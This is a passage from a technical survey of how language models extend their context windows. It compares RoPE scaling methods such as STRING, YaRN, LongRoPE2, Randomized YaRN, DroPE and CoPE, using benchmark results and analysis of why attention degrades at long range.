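The newest release, Qwen4-35B-A3B, is a smaller open model with an advertised context of a million tokens, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). According to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026), the larger Qwen4-Max is closed, so outsiders cannot inspect its rotation settings or rerun it with a different scale factor. Kimi K3 does not use RoPE, so RoPE stretching does not apply to it.

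The longest inputs on RULER's public leaderboard fill only half of Qwen3.5's native window, so the leaderboard's scores do not measure how well the model uses the part of the window that YaRN adds.

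## Llama 3.1 and the rarity of long distances in training

Meta trained Llama 3.1 at 128,000 tokens, yet the 70B version passes RULER only up to 64,000. This shortfall is within the training length, so rotation angles absent from training cannot explain it. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* that long distances between tokens occur too rarely in training for models to learn to use them.

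### Counting distances

In a sequence of L tokens, L − 1 pairs of tokens are one position apart, L − 2 pairs are two positions apart, and only the first and last tokens are L − 1 apart. Distance i therefore occurs

f(i) = L − i

times. For a whole training corpus, the count is a sum over its sequences s, each cut to the training window:

f(i) = Σ_s max(|s| − i, 0)

A text shorter than i tokens adds nothing to the count for distance i, so short documents make long distances even rarer. An and colleagues counted distances in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens, with a window of 2,048 tokens. About a fifth of the sequences were 256 to 512 tokens long, and another fifth were close to 2,048, mostly because long documents were split into pieces of that size. The table compares their figures with two cases calculated from the formula.

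| Training sequences | Distances of 1,024 or more | Distances of 1,536 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 tokens long | 25% | 6.3% |
| SlimPajama | under 20% | under 5% |
| Lengths spread evenly from 1 to 2,048 | 12.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the imbalance arises because a window contains fewer pairs of tokens at longer distances. Even if every document filled the window, the longest quarter of the distances would make up only a sixteenth of all pairs.

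Developers do select long texts for the final stage of training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage with a window of 32,768 tokens, in which 75% of the text was between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens long and the rest was between 4,096 and 16,384. If lengths were spread evenly within each range, about 3% of all token pairs would be more than two-thirds of the window apart. If every text filled the window, that share would be 11%.

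### Two models with different windows

An and colleagues tested whether exposure to long distances matters by training two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on a trillion SlimPajama tokens. One had a context window of 2,048 tokens and the other 4,096, and neither used stretched rotary embeddings.

After every 10 billion tokens of training, they measured each model's effective length. They hid four six-digit numbers in a series of essays and asked the model to return them. They lengthened the text 128 tokens at a time, running 500 trials at each length, until the model could no longer return at least two of the four numbers.

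The model trained with a 4,096-token window reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the model with a 2,048-token window needed about a trillion. When An and colleagues plotted effective length against how often that distance had occurred in training, instead of against total training tokens, the two models' curves matched. Each model reached an effective length of 1,280 after that distance had occurred about 100 billion times. Both took about 300 billion training tokens to reach 1,024, because distances up to that length occur about equally often with either window.

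This is a close match, but it rests on two training runs, and a distance of 1,280 tokens can occur only in a document longer than that. The larger window also gave its model more passages in which a word depends on distant text, and the model may have learned from those dependencies rather than from the number of token pairs. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) lends some support to this explanation. It finds that the frequencies a trained transformer relies on depend on how far apart related tokens are in its training data. For dependencies spread over a width of W tokens, it derives a best frequency of about 1/W, so a width of 1,000 tokens would favour a pair of dimensions with a wavelength of about 6,300 tokens. By this account, the important quantity is how often distant text is useful for prediction, which L − i does not measure.

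Other models in An and colleagues' tests suggest that the total number of times a distance occurs in training matters more than its share of the training pairs. TinyLlama 1.1B, which has a 2,048-token window, retrieved the needles in 38.0% of tests after a trillion tokens of training and in 69.8% after three trillion. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B scored 98.0% and 99.8% at their original lengths, although long distances are rare within their windows too. However, more training improves models in many ways, so these scores are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

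The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.0% at 128,000 tokens. It did much worse when the needle was more than 90,000 tokens from the question. All 13 open models that An and colleagues checked failed most often when the needle was in the first third of the text, farthest from the question.

### Reusing common distances

If rare distances are the problem, replacing them with common ones should help, even without retraining. An and colleagues do this with STRING, short for "shifted rotary position embedding". Take a text of nine tokens. The distances from its last token back to each token, starting with the first, are

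8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

STRING treats 6, 7 and 8 as too rare to use. It keeps the three nearest distances as they are and subtracts 3 from all the others:

5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0

It then adds a small constant to the six shifted distances, so that no distant token appears to be at distance 0. In the main experiments, the shift is a third of the training window and the constant is 128.

For Llama 3.1, distances below about 43,700 stay the same. A token 100,000 back gets a distance of about 56,400, and the largest distance in use falls from 131,071 to about 87,500. The new distances are out of order, because a token 50,000 back gets a distance of about 6,400, which is nearer than a token 10,000 back. Tokens within a distant passage keep their normal distances from one another unless they are far apart, which may be why the model can still read the passage.

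An and colleagues tried shifts from a fifth to a half of the window. Needle scores rose with the size of the shift, but more slowly beyond a third. Dropping the longest third of the distances therefore did not lower the models' scores on this test.

### Results at 128,000 tokens

STRING improved the RULER scores of all three models that An and colleagues tested at 128,000 tokens. Each cell gives the score without STRING, then the score with it.

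| Category | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (8 tasks) | 92.6 / 94.0 | 78.9 / 92.7 | 48.0 / 91.2 |
| Variable tracking (1 task) | 70.4 / 88.1 | 59.2 / 95.6 | 79.0 / 98.4 |
| Aggregation (2 tasks) | 36.2 / 37.6 | 39.8 / 50.0 | 70.3 / 83.7 |
| Question answering (2 tasks) | 58.8 / 62.7 | 47.6 / 63.0 | 47.2 / 52.2 |
| Average of 13 tasks | 77.0 / 80.0 | 66.6 / 81.7 | 53.7 / 84.6 |

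None of the three models reaches RULER's pass mark of 85.6% at this length, but the two larger ones do at 100,000 tokens, where Llama scores 87.2% and Qwen2 scores 87.8%. Hsieh and colleagues report effective lengths without STRING of 64,000 tokens for Llama and 32,000 for Qwen2. An and colleagues list 64,000 for Qwen2, although it scored only 79.8% at that length. An and colleagues give no scores for the unmodified models at 100,000 tokens, so part of the apparent increase may come from testing an extra length between 64,000 and 128,000.

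Llama 3.1 70B gained 15 points and the 8B version only 3, so the larger model again scores higher at this length. *HELMET* reports unexpected trends for Llama 3.1 at 128,000 tokens on both RULER and InfiniteBench, a set of longer and partly more realistic tasks, but more consistent rankings on its own tasks. Some of the 70B model's gain may therefore come from correcting a weakness specific to these benchmarks.

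Nearly half of the 8B model's gain came from variable tracking, one of the 13 tasks. Its score on the aggregation tasks barely changed. That score had already fallen to 54.1% at 32,000 tokens, where STRING with this shift has no effect, so too little training on the longest distances is unlikely to be the main reason the model miscounts words.

The gains on InfiniteBench are even more concentrated. STRING raised the 8B model's average from 46.4 to 52.5 and the 70B model's from 45.3 to 56.9. On a task that requires finding the value for a given key in a long list, the 70B model's score rose from 2.2% to 76.1%. That task accounts for about 70% of the 70B model's total gain and 75% of the 8B model's. Across the other eight tasks, the average gain was 3.9 points for the 70B model and 1.7 for the 8B model.

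The 1.3B model with the 2,048-token window gives the cleanest evidence for the rarity explanation, because its training corpus is public and its rotation is unstretched. STRING raised the model's score on the four-needle test at its full training length from 56.6% to 84.6%. An and colleagues also tested five older methods, including YaRN and Self-Extend. They configured each method as if the model's original length were two thirds of its actual length, then stretched that shorter length by a factor of 1.5, which reduces the use of the rarest distances or angles. All five methods improved the score, to between 60.2% and 74.4%.

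On RULER with Llama 3.1 8B, however, none of the four older methods tested improved the average score. YaRN averaged 76.3%, slightly below the unmodified model, and lowered the variable tracking score from 70.4% to 39.8%. Llama 3.1 already has a rescaled rotation, so this test applied a second rescaling without further training to adapt the model to it.

### Llama 3.1's own scaling

Inna432's *Update config.json*, a proposed edit to the 8B model's configuration file, shows the settings of the first rescaling: a base of 500,000, an original length of 8,192, a factor of 8, and limits of 1 and 4. Hugging Face's software library applies them as NTK-by-parts does. Pairs that complete more than four turns within 8,192 tokens keep their frequency, those that complete less than one have it divided by 8, and the rest get a weighted average of the original and divided frequencies. YaRN's usual upper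 limit is 32 turns, so Llama 3.1 leaves more of the fast pairs unchanged. The table compares the two rules at a factor of 8.

| Pair | Wavelength before scaling | Turns in 8,192 tokens | Slowed by Llama 3.1 | Slowed by YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 252 | 32.5 | 1× | 1× |
| 28 | 1,957 | 4.2 | 1× | 4.7× |
| 31 | 3,619 | 2.3 | 2.0× | 6.2× |
| 35 | 8,219 | 0.997 | 8× | 8× |
| 63 | 2.56 million | 0.003 | 8× | 8× |

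Hugging Face's *Utilities for Rotary Embedding* lists an attention factor for YaRN but none for Llama 3.1's scaling, so the model lacks YaRN's sharpened attention. The label "YaRN-style" accurately describes how Llama 3.1 scales the frequencies, but the method as a whole is closer to NTK-by-parts.

Llama 3.1 extends the context from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, a factor of 16, but slows the rotation of the slow pairs by only a factor of 8. Each slow pair therefore has the same angle at a distance of 65,536 tokens as it had at 8,192 in pretraining. At longer distances, nearly all the slow pairs turn further than they did in pretraining. Pair 45, for example, covered 46 degrees in pretraining and reaches 92 degrees at 131,072 tokens. If Meta used the released settings during its long-context training, the model could have learned the angles for distances over 65,536 tokens only from sequences longer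 than that.

The technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta raised the 405B model's context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion training tokens. Each stage ended once the model's short-text scores had recovered and it solved needle tests perfectly. A model could meet that standard and still be poor at RULER's harder tasks, since the 8B and 70B versions are both near-perfect on the plain needle task at full length.

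If all 800 billion tokens had come from texts that filled a 131,072-token window, a distance of 100,000 would have occurred about 190 billion times. The true number must be much lower, because the earlier stages used shorter windows and real documents vary in length. An and colleagues' small models could handle a distance of 1,280 only after it had occurred about 100 billion times in training, so a shortage is plausible. But the number required may be lower for a larger model and higher for a longer distance, and Meta has not published how long the documents in each stage were. An and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot count distances directly for Llama 3.1 without those lengths, and that their own training runs stop at 4,096 tokens.

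### Qwen2's larger gain

Qwen2 72B gained 31 points with STRING, twice as much as Llama 3.1 70B, but its gain is weaker evidence about rare distances. It was trained on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, so longer distances were absent from its training rather than rare. STRING may have helped mainly by reducing the number of unseen positions. Some remained, because a shift of a third of 128,000 still leaves distances of up to about 86,000.

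Part of the gain may also come from a difference in settings, such as whether YaRN was on. Qwen2 scored 84.6% at 128,000 tokens with STRING but only 79.8% at 64,000 without it, even though all the distances in the shorter text are below the longest that STRING uses. If long distances alone were lowering the unmodified model's scores, it should have done at least as well on the shorter text. The unmodified scores at 128,000 tokens are identical to those that Hsieh and colleagues published, so An and colleagues may have taken them from there and run only the STRING versions themselves, possibly with different settings.

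### Later tests

Two groups have since run similar comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens. *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DPE, which gives different groups of rotated pairs different maximum distances. One of DPE's developers, Chenxin An, also led the work on STRING. *LaMPE* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that compresses distances by an amount that depends on the input length.

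| Comparison | Benchmark | Unmodified | YaRN | Self-Extend | STRING | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRING, 2024 | RULER | 77.0 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.0 | – |
| DPE, 2025 | RULER | 74.0 | 72.0 | 82.2 | – | 81.9 |
| LaMPE, 2025 | InfiniteBench, 7 tasks | 54.8 | 47.0 | 56.0 | 60.7 | 62.9 |

Zhang and colleagues confirm that STRING helps, with a gain of 5.9 points compared with the 6.1 that An and colleagues reported on a slightly different set of tasks. Most of the gain again came from finding the value for a key.

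The RULER results are less settled. The two groups' scores for the unmodified 8B model differ by 3 points, which is as large as STRING's entire gain on that model. Self-Extend made no difference in An and colleagues' test but added 8 points in the DPE comparison. If the later result is right, avoiding the longest distances helps more generally than the 2024 results suggested. In all three comparisons, adding YaRN to Llama 3.1 without retraining lowered its scores.

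LaMPE keeps distances in their original order, unlike STRING, and still does slightly better. To design it, Zhang and colleagues squeezed the distances in a text into ranges of different sizes and measured the perplexity of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Perplexity was lowest for shorter inputs when they used only part of the trained range, but for longer inputs it kept falling as they expanded the range to its full trained size. The largest trained distances are therefore worth using when a text is long enough to need the extra resolution, even though they are rarer in training.

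The DPE experiments also suggest that a distance can be well trained for some dimension pairs and poorly trained for others. Lu, Zhao and colleagues took Llama 3 8B, whose original length is 8,192 tokens, and varied the maximum distance for one group of pairs at a time while holding the others at half the original length. Needle accuracy hardly changed when they varied the fastest or the slowest pairs, but it collapsed when the middle pairs went beyond the original length. The fastest pairs had already been through every angle many times in training, and the slowest barely turn even over 128,000 tokens. This experiment concerns distances that were absent from training, but the same reasoning should apply to rare ones, which may still give most pairs familiar angles.

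*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives three causes of short effective context: too little training on long distances, a position signal that weakens with distance, and competition between keys for attention weight. STRING's results are hard to attribute to the first cause alone. Because f(i) always falls as i rises, any shift that makes a distance more common also makes it shorter. By Men and colleagues' formula, a matching key tends to lose its advantage over a random one as distance grows, so moving the evidence closer could raise its score even in a model trained equally on every distance. Separating the effect of frequency from that of distance requires changing the training, for instance by sampling large position numbers so that long distances become common.

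## LongRoPE2 and Randomized YaRN: retraining to close the gap

STRING works on models that have finished training, but two later methods also change the training. LongRoPE2 slows the rotation of more pairs than earlier methods do, then trains the model on long texts. Randomized YaRN keeps the training texts short but spreads their position numbers over a longer range.

### An earlier critical dimension

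*LongRoPE2* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that slowing by the scale factor s is not enough for the pairs that never complete a turn, so unseen angles are not the whole problem. The paper stretched Phi3-mini, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter model, from 2,048 to 131,072 tokens, which makes s = 64. YaRN slowed the slow pairs by exactly 64 and did worse than two methods with larger factors. One was *LongRoPE* (2024), which searches for a separate factor for each pair and claimed a window of about two million tokens after fine-tuning at up to 256,000. The other, a form of NTK scaling, used much larger factors than LongRoPE but scored lower at 128,000 tokens, so more slowing is not always better.

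Shang and colleagues propose that the slow pairs get too little training even at the angles they reach. Phi3-mini's slowest pair covers only 4% of a turn, and its largest angles occur between tokens at opposite ends of the text, which seldom depend on each other. The model can then use a narrower range of angles than it has seen, so the pair must be slowed by a factor larger than s. Shang and colleagues extend this argument to some pairs that complete a turn, which would put the critical dimension earlier than the formula does.

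LongRoPE2's search put the boundary at pair 25 instead of 31 in Phi3-mini, and at pair 30 instead of 35 in Llama 3 8B. By the wavelength formula, pair 25 in Phi3-mini completes 2.7 turns within the original length, and pair 30 in Llama 3 8B completes 2.8. Raising YaRN's lower limit from one turn to three would reproduce both boundaries, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

Undertraining is a better explanation for the slowest pairs than for those near the new boundary. Pair 30 in Llama 3 8B completes a full turn every 2,948 tokens, and 59% of all token pairs in a full window of 8,192 are no farther apart than that. Every angle of pair 30 therefore occurred often in pretraining. The explanation can still hold if words rarely depend on text one or two thousand tokens back, but Shang and colleagues did not count such dependencies.

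### Searching with needles, training with two rotations

LongRoPE2 finds its boundary and factors by testing candidates and keeping those with the lowest perplexity. Shang and colleagues placed a sentence with a magic number at the start of each of ten books and a question about it at the end, then measured perplexity on the answer alone instead of averaging over every token.

The search keeps a population of 64 candidates and randomly varies the best ones for 40 rounds. Each candidate has a boundary between the pair that completes ten turns and the pair that the formula gives (pairs 24 to 35 in Llama 3 8B). The faster pairs, before the boundary, follow the NTK rule. Beyond the boundary, the factors lie between s and 2s and never decrease from one pair to the next.

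Shang and colleagues repeated the search using ordinary perplexity on the same books. After the same training, Llama scored 78.7% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 82.0% for the needle search, and Phi3-mini scored 50.2%, compared with 58.8%. Up to 64,000 tokens, the scores from the two searches were within 3 points of each other. The needles use RULER's wording, so the needle search may favour that benchmark's retrieval tasks.

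Next, they trained each model on 10 billion tokens, using two rotations. Three billion came from texts that fit the original window, which the model read with its original rotation. The rest came from texts of up to 200,000 tokens, which it read with the slowed rotation. Short texts shared a 128,000-token segment, with a mask that stopped them from attending to one another. Li summarises the objective as

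L = η·L_short(θ_orig) + (1 − η)·L_long(θ_scaled)

where η is the weight on short texts. At inference, the software keeps the original rotation until the input and output together exceed the original window. It then switches to the slowed rotation and recomputes the stored keys once.

### RULER scores and short-task retention

The table gives RULER averages in percent. "Earlier boundary" marks versions of YaRN and NTK that use the boundary from LongRoPE2's search. NTK here means using the larger base from Liu and colleagues' formula. The last column uses the 79.4% pass mark that Hsieh and colleagues set for base models, because Shang and colleagues tested models without chat training.

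| Model | Method | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini | YaRN | 85.7 | 76.0 | 65.2 | 52.2 | 39.4 | 4K |
| Phi3-mini | YaRN, earlier boundary | 86.6 | 74.5 | 67.7 | 52.7 | 44.4 | 4K |
| Phi3-mini | NTK | 91.3 | 80.6 | 72.8 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 16K |
| Phi3-mini | NTK, earlier boundary | 90.5 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 63.6 | 54.4 | 16K |
| Phi3-mini | LongRoPE | 88.4 | 79.5 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 53.7 | 16K |
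| Phi3-mini | LongRoPE2 | 90.4 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 16K |
| Llama 3 8B | YaRN | 91.9 | 84.7 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 49.4 | 16K |
| Llama 3 8B | YaRN, earlier boundary | 94.2 | 89.2 | 82.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 | 32K |
| Llama 3 8B | NTK | 94.4 | 91.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 73.2 | 32K |
| Llama 3 8B | NTK, earlier boundary | 94.4 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 83.2 | 77.3 | 64K |
| Llama 3 8B | LongRoPE | 94.6 | 91.0 | 86.6 | 81.2 | 73.4 | 64K |
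| Llama 3 8B | LongRoPE2 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 85.6 | 82.0 | at least 128K |

Of the methods here, only LongRoPE2 gives Llama 3 8B an effective length of 128,000 tokens, though this would drop to 64,000 under the 85.6% pass mark used for chat models. Shang and colleagues also claim an effective length of 128,000 tokens for Phi3-mini, but its score of 58.8% is far below either pass mark.

The most direct test of LongRoPE2's hypothesis is to change only the boundary. On Llama 3 8B, this raised YaRN's score at 128,000 tokens by 22 points. Pairs 30 to 34 had already completed a turn in pretraining, so under the theory of unseen angles, slowing them further should not help. But the same change also raised YaRN's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 42.5% to 50.3%. GSM8K problems fit easily in the original window, so the YaRN run with the original boundary may have been poor in general.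 In the other three comparisons, the earlier boundary added 4 to 5 points at 128,000 tokens.

Even those smaller gains may have another explanation. Men and colleagues would expect slower rotation to help a matching key keep its advantage over a random one, regardless of how well the model had learned each angle. Shang and colleagues varied the rotation but not how often long dependencies occurred in the training data, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

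On short tasks, LongRoPE2 kept 97.6% of Phi3-mini's original average and 98.6% of Llama's.

| Model and test | Original | YaRN | NTK | LongRoPE | LongRoPE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini, five tests | 63.2 | 53.6 | 57.3 | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| Phi3-mini, GSM8K | 78.5 | 57.4 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, five tests | 56.5 | 52.1 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 54.1 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 48.9 | 50.8 |

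The remaining loss must come from changes to the weights, because LongRoPE2 uses the original rotation on short prompts. When Shang and colleagues trained with the slowed rotation alone, GSM8K scores fell to 64.7% for Phi3-mini and 48.4% for Llama. RULER scores at 128,000 tokens fell by only 2.6 and 1.9 points, so training with both rotations explains little of LongRoPE2's lead over YaRN on long inputs.

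### Retrieval improves, counting does not

Llama averages 82.0% at 128,000 tokens but does very poorly on one task. Its eight retrieval scores average 96.7%, and it scores 92.6% on variable tracking. On the common-words task, which requires counting across the whole text, its score falls from 98.5% at 4,000 tokens to 63.9% at 32,000 and 9.0% at 128,000. That task accounts for more than half of the decline in the overall average. Question answering falls from 69.5% to 53.0%.

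Phi3-mini also fails at retrieval when there are enough decoys. It finds a single needle at 128,000 tokens at least 95% of the time, but when the whole text consists of needles with long codes, it scores 18% at that length, down from 97% at 4,000 tokens.

More realistic benchmarks show a similar contrast. On LOFT, a set of document-retrieval tasks, Llama averaged 74.3% with LongRoPE2, 67.1% with NTK and 26.1% with YaRN. On InfiniteBench, Llama found the value for a key 88% of the time with LongRoPE2 and 74% with LongRoPE, but its scores on multiple-choice questions were close, at 46.7% and 45.9%. The better factors mostly improved retrieval, which is also what the search optimized for.

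### Short texts with long positions

*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, by Manas Mehta, Fangcong Yin and Greg Durrett of New York University, describes a method that needs no long training texts. For a text of L tokens, the method draws L different numbers at random from a longer range and sorts them, then assigns them to the tokens in order as positions. If 8,000 tokens get positions between 1 and 16,000, the gaps between neighbours vary but average two positions, and the first and last tokens are nearly 16,000 apart. YaRN then rotates each token according to its assigned position.

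The range grows during training. For Qwen2.5 7B on one task, its upper limit rose from 8,000 to 10,000, then 12,000 and finally 16,000. At test time, positions are consecutive again.

Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of up to about 8,000 tokens and tested them at up to 128,000. Their BABILong questions require three facts scattered through a book. For example, a football might enter the garden twice, and the model must say where it was before the second time. There are about 305 questions at each length. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Trained YaRN" means ordinary fine-tuning with YaRN switched on. PoSE splits each text in two and inserts one random gap between the halves.

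| Model | Method | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | YaRN, no fine-tuning | 22.0 | 25.6 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning without YaRN | 93.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 | 90.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trained YaRN | 89.5 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PoSE | 89.5 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Randomized YaRN | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 90.2 | 83.9 |
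| Olmo 3 7B | Trained YaRN | 95.7 | 98.0 | 89.5 | 78.0 | 67.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Randomized YaRN | 98.7 | 96.4 | 91.5 | 87.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | Trained YaRN | 97.4 | 96.7 | 91.1 | 85.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | Randomized YaRN | 97.4 | 97.4 | 95.1 | 90.5 | 87.5 |

The second task, multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), uses long conversations with several similar requests. For example, the model might have to reproduce word for word the first of several formal letters about planning, with a given string in front. Training used 60 conversations of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Scores measure how similar the output is to the correct text. Each length range has only about 30 test conversations.

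| Model | Method | 4K–8K | 8K–16K | 16K–32K | 32K–64K | 64K–128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning without YaRN | 99.8 | 96.6 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trained YaRN | 89.1 | 69.2 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PoSE | 77.8 | 54.5 | 43.1 | 53.6 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Randomized YaRN | 96.0 | 69.2 | 79.8 | 72.8 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Trained YaRN | 72.4 | 63.9 | 40.5 | 36.5 | 11.9 |
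| Olmo 3 7B | Randomized YaRN | 77.4 | 62.8 | 53.1 | 39.7 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | Trained YaRN | 96.3 | 93.6 | 84.3 | 80.2 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | Randomized YaRN | 95.9 | 99.8 | 93.6 | 90.2 | 81.9 |

Random positions helped most at the greatest lengths, adding 17 points on BABILong and 25 on MRCR for Qwen2.5. Neither version of the training used texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, so neither could train the model to handle the larger number of keys that compete for attention in longer texts. The extra points must therefore come from how the model handles position.

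### Practice with large angles is not the whole story

Mehta and colleagues explain that random positions expose the model during training to the rotations that occur in longer texts. Their settings for Qwen2.5 only partly fit this explanation. They fine-tuned with s = 2 and positions up to 16,000, then tested with s = 4. The slowest pairs turn half as fast in testing as in fine-tuning, so the largest angle they reached in fine-tuning corresponds to a distance of 32,000 tokens in the test, but the largest gains came well beyond that. Pretraining had covered the larger angles, since Qwen2.5's original length is 32,000, but fine-tuning did not.

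PoSE's results are a second reason for doubt. Its positions went up to 32,000, twice as far as those of Randomized YaRN, but on average it did worse than even Trained YaRN on both tasks. PoSE changes the spacing at only one point in each text, whereas Randomized YaRN changes it everywhere. Perhaps Randomized YaRN teaches the model to rely less on exact spacing, which would help at any distance. Growing the range gradually also seems to matter. Without it, Qwen2.5's average MRCR score beyond the fine-tuning length fell from 72.7% to 66.5%, although the score between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens rose by 2 points.

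The tests are also narrower than the word "reasoning" suggests, because Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same task they tested it on. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 scored 20.3% on BABILong with no filler and 18.7% at 128,000 tokens, so its original failure had little to do with length. Fine-tuning taught it the task, and random positions helped it apply what it had learned to longer texts.

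LongBench v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about real documents, is closer to ordinary use, but it did not show the large gains seen on BABILong and MRCR. The models were fine-tuned at up to 32,000 tokens and tested on documents of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Qwen2.5 scored 41.2% with Randomized YaRN and 39.7% with Trained YaRN, a difference of two questions out of 131. Olmo 3 scored 37.1% with Randomized YaRN and 32.7% with Trained YaRN, a difference of six questions out of 138.

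### Removing or clipping the rotation

Gelberg and colleagues remove RoPE after pretraining and retrain the model briefly at its original length, a method they call DroPE. The model can still infer word order because each token attends only to earlier ones. They argue that any rescaling does some harm, because keeping the slow pairs within their trained angles means slowing them by a factor of at least s, which disturbs the attention heads that match content across long distances. They tested SmolLM, which has 360 million parameters and an original length of 2,048 tokens. At twice that length, it found a needle 74.9% of the time with DroPE, 48.3% with YaRN and 44.2% with LongRoPE2. At eight times the length, the scores were 52.2%, 12.2% and 16.5%. The comparison favours DroPE, which included at least 30 billion tokens of retraining, whereas the other methods rescaled the original model. Across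 all the LongBench tasks, DroPE's average was only slightly higher than YaRN's, at 13.8 against 13.1. DroPE has no rotation and therefore no unseen or undertrained angles, so its own decline with length needs another explanation, such as competition from more keys.

*CoPE* clips the 20 slowest pairs, multiplying their frequencies by a weight that falls smoothly to zero, so the last pair stops rotating. The faster pairs are unchanged. Its developers trained Llama 3 8B with and without clipping on 20 billion tokens at a length of 64,000, followed by a billion tokens of chat data. For longer tests, they added YaRN with a factor of 4. On HELMET, clipping raised the average from 52.9 to 58.7 at 64,000 tokens and from 44.3 to 52.7 at 128,000. Scores on short benchmarks stayed the same or rose slightly. Much of the slow rotation therefore seems unnecessary, but clipping all 29 pairs that never complete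 a turn in pretraining worked less well than clipping 20. Clipping also helped with tasks other than retrieval. At 64,000 tokens, it raised the summarisation score from 11.1 to 30.9, while recall barely changed. At 256,000 tokens, it raised the average from 14.4 to 28.5, but that average covers only three kinds of task, and more than half of the gain came from summarisation. Recall with clipping still fell from 97.9% at 64,000 tokens to 34.0% at 256,000, slightly below the 36.9% of a version that set the slow frequencies abruptly to zero.

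## Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B: two ways attention fails at long range

*CoPE* suggests that a model can do without much of its slowest rotation. The fast pairs are harder to remove because they distinguish neighbouring tokens, but they also add fluctuations that can give an irrelevant token more attention than a relevant one. In September 2026, Yuyang Wu, Yufeng Du and Hao Peng derived formulas for both effects in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope* and measured them in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts ran from 500 to about 16,000 tokens, so Qwen3-8B needed no stretching, while Llama 3.1 used its usual scaling throughout.

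### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

Both definitions concern a single attention head. They hold the content of the query and keys fixed and vary only the distance m between them. Let S₁(m) and S₂(m) be the scores of two keys at the same distance, and let

D(m) = S₁(m) − S₂(m)

be the margin between them, with the keys numbered so that D(0) is positive. A semantic reversal occurs at any distance where D(m) is negative. Over a text of M tokens, the reversal probability p_rev is the share of distances from 0 to M − 1 at which this happens. In Wu, Du and Peng's example, the query is "country" and the keys are "France" and "chair". "France" has the higher score at distance 0, but at some other distance "chair" overtakes it, although neither word has changed and neither is closer to the query.

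Positional insensitivity concerns one key that moves by one token. The normalized response is

g(m) = |S(m + 1) − S(m)| / U

where U is the square root of the summed squares of the wave heights, one wave per rotated pair. Dividing by U removes the effect of vector size. The head is insensitive at distance m if g(m) is below a chosen threshold ζ. This matters when a model has to return the item immediately after a given one in a list, since the right answer and its neighbour then get nearly the same score.

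A margin with two waves shows how the problems are linked. Suppose that

D(m) = cos(m) + 0.5

where the cosine comes from pair 0, which turns by one radian per token, and the 0.5 comes from a pair so slow that its angle hardly changes. The margin is 1.5 at distance 0 and −0.49 at distance 3, so the preference has flipped. Over a long text it is negative at a third of all distances. Halving the fast wave gives 0.5·cos(m) + 0.5, which never goes below zero, but the largest one-token change also halves, from 0.96 to 0.48. Without the fast wave, the margin is the same at every distance and carries no information about position.

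### Why fast pairs behave like noise

A pair that turns many times within a text raises the score at some distances and lowers it at others, and over the whole text these effects nearly cancel. Let U_H be the combined height of the fast waves, calculated like U. Wu, Du and Peng prove that the fast pairs' total contribution has a mean within ε·U_H of zero and a variance within ε·U_H² of U_H²/2, where ε is a chosen error. They then treat the score as if distance produced random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. If the margin has mean μ and standard deviation σ over all distances, the estimate is

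p_rev ≈ Φ(−μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean advantage of two standard deviations gives reversals at 2.3% of distances, an advantage of one gives 16%, and no advantage gives 50%.

Slow pairs, by contrast, can support a steady preference for one key but can hardly distinguish neighbouring positions. Qwen3's pair 40 turns by 0.00018 radians per token, so moving a key by one token changes that pair's contribution by less than 0.02% of its amplitude.

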